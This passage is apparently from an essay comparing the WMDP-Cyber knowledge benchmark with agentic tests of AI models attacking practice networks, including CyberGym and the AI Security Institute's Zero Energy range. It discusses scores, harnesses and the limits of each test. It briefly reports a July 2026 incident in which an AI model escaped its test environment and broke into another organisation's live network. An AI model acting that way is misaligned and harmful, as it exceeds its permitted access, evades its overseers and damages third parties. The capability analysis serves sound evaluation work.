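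*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed multiple-choice questions, has a way to separate the two cases. Suppose a model sees only the options, which are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. It might choose the can because it is the only drink, which is a shortcut. Or it might choose the can because it infers that the question is about recycling, which is more or less how the writer intended it to answer. *BenchMarker* therefore flags a question only if models choose the right option but can't reconstruct the question. O'Brien and colleagues didn't apply this check, so some of their 405 questions are probably sound.

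Their audit covered only biology. In WMDP-Cyber, option length would not help answer a question like the one about eax, whose options are all numbers, but it might help with questions about what a tool is for.

Four answer options may also be too few, since an attacker choosing what to try next usually has more than four possibilities. In *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026), models that scored nearly perfectly with a few options often did worse with a hundred, mainly because they had to reject more answers that resembled the right one.

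O'Brien and colleagues still defend the multiple-choice format as standardised and easy to use at scale. It also works on models not trained for conversation or tool use, which an agentic test can't assess fairly.

### From knowledge to an attack

Even perfect multiple-choice questions would miss much of what an attack involves. They can test knowledge of what Metasploit does, but an attacker also has to run it, read the error message, work out that the target has a different version of the software, and try again.

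Suppose an attack takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. It will complete the whole attack only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). If the model can detect a failed step and retry it once, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole attack about 82% of the time, with no added knowledge. Real steps aren't independent like this, but retrying can make a large difference.

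WMDP is also a fixed set of questions, while attackers' tools and targets change. Li and colleagues warn that relying on it alone after unlearning could create a false sense of safety. They recommend adding other tests, perhaps including open-ended conversations.

The leading models of 2026 all score around 90% on WMDP-Cyber, so all of them would exceed any sensible threshold for further testing. Testing them all is probably right, but the scores don't help anyone choose which model to test first. WMDP-Cyber remains more useful for small models and for models from which somebody has tried to remove knowledge.

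### Tests in which models attack

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built *CyberGym*, a test for AI agents (models with tools), from 1,507 real vulnerabilities in 188 software projects. The first author is Zhun Wang of the University of California, Berkeley, not Ruoyu Wang. In the main task, an agent receives a description of a flaw and the program's code from before the repair. It must write an input that triggers the flaw, and it can run the program and revise its attempt based on the result. It succeeds if the input crashes the old version but not the repaired one. For the program that copies a name into 64 bytes of memory, the agent would have to supply a name long enough to crash the old version. The repaired version would check the length and handle the same name safely.

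In 2025 the best agents succeeded about 20% of the time. GPT-5's success rate rose from 7.7% to 22.0% when it could reason at length, although its stored knowledge was the same. Models specialised in software engineering succeeded at most 2% of the time. The agents also found 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities, so success on the test carries over to real software.

CyberGym tests only one part of an attack, crashing a program, which is much easier than taking control of it. It is limited to memory errors, mostly in C and C++ programs. Agents also have the source code, so the test doesn't measure whether they could find a flaw from the binary alone, as researchers in Ruoyu Wang's field do.

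The UK government's AI Security Institute tests AI models on whole attacks against practice networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models have since compromised Zero Energy, the institute's hardest network so far. The network's designers planned for likely attacks, had its security reviewed and left no deliberate way in.

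GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and a technical fault unrelated to the model stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the quickest run at 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

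The conditions favoured the models. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Switching off the safeguards makes sense in a test of what a model can do, since attackers may find a way round them. The lack of defenders is a bigger limitation, because a real attacker has to avoid detection.

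Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by a company that tests AI models for security risks, includes separate scores for individual skills.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation (Irregular) | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation (Irregular) | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion (Irregular) | 51% | 52% |
| Zero Energy (AI Security Institute) | no successes | 11 of 11 completed runs |

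GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evasion, the skill defenders would have tested most. Irregular also found that it could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Even so, the company judged that attackers using the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

GPT-5.6 Sol did well on two of the three skills but never completed the attack on Zero Energy. Even practical tests of separate skills can therefore be a poor guide to whether a model can complete a whole attack, so Li and colleagues were right to be cautious about high scores on a knowledge test.

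A model's offensive capability also depends on its harness, the software that gives it tools and manages its work. The consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. Constantin (2026) reports in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* that a cheap harness then closed the gap. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that testing models in isolation understates the risk. It also describes an incident in July 2026 in which an AI model escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's live network. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services, so it benefits from such warnings, but the harness result supports its conclusion about isolated testing.

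Agentic tests also become outdated. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can write exploits, but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model may have learned about the older ones in training. Zhun Wang and colleagues used more recent vulnerabilities to check whether such prior exposure affected results on CyberGym, and found no strong effect.

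### Comparing the two kinds of score

The best check on WMDP-Cyber would be to test whether, among models with widely different scores, the higher scorers succeed more often in practice attacks. Li and colleagues didn't do this. Some models probably now have both a WMDP-Cyber score and practice-attack results, since Anthropic has used CyberGym to assess Claude models and Meta has published a WMDP-Cyber score for Claude Opus 4.6. But the models in Meta's comparison scored so close together that any correlation with success in attacks could easily be due to chance.

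Comparing older and newer models doesn't show whether WMDP-Cyber scores track offensive capability either. Scores rose sharply between 2024 and 2026, while models became much better at carrying out attacks. But models also improved at almost everything else, so both could have risen without one being a good guide to the other.

GPT-5.4 already scored near the ceiling on WMDP-Cyber, so the benchmark could show only a small part of the difference between later OpenAI models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which performed very differently on Zero Energy.

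### Why developers and researchers still use WMDP

WMDP costs much less to run than an agentic test. A model answers each question with a single letter, so running all of WMDP-Cyber probably costs a few dollars. The CyberGym experiments on eleven models used over $40,000 of paid model access and 1,000 hours on high-end AI chips. The developers of *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a model trained for cybersecurity, found it too demanding to run all 1,507 CyberGym tasks at every stage of their work, so they chose a representative 200.

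WMDP-Cyber also covers subjects that CyberGym leaves out, including network traffic and what attackers do after breaking in. Anyone can download the questions and test a model on them without a practice network or agent software. These are good reasons to use it as a first screen, particularly for researchers with little money.

Meta reported WMDP-Cyber scores in 2026, while xAI relied on other cybersecurity tests, including CyberGym. The developers of Claude, Kimi and GLM have also used CyberGym in reports on their models.

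OpenAI rates a model's cyber risk as Critical, its highest level, if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. After preliminary tests, OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level. A WMDP score could not have settled the question, because WMDP measures knowledge, which is only part of either ability.

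Researchers also use WMDP to test safeguards such as unlearning and data filtering, mainly to see whether a model has lost knowledge. Scores do fall when it has, as the filtered biology models showed. It is less certain that losing the knowledge makes a model less useful in an attack.

### Wang's later work

Arizona State University's profile of Ruoyu Wang links to stories about a study that found over a million vulnerable routers and cameras still online, and about a project to combine human skill with automated security tools.

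Wang belongs to Shellphish, a hacking team that entered DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. ASU's profile describes Shellphish's AI-powered security system as the team's work and doesn't specify Wang's role. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) is a benchmark for similar work that tests whether agents can both find and repair vulnerabilities.
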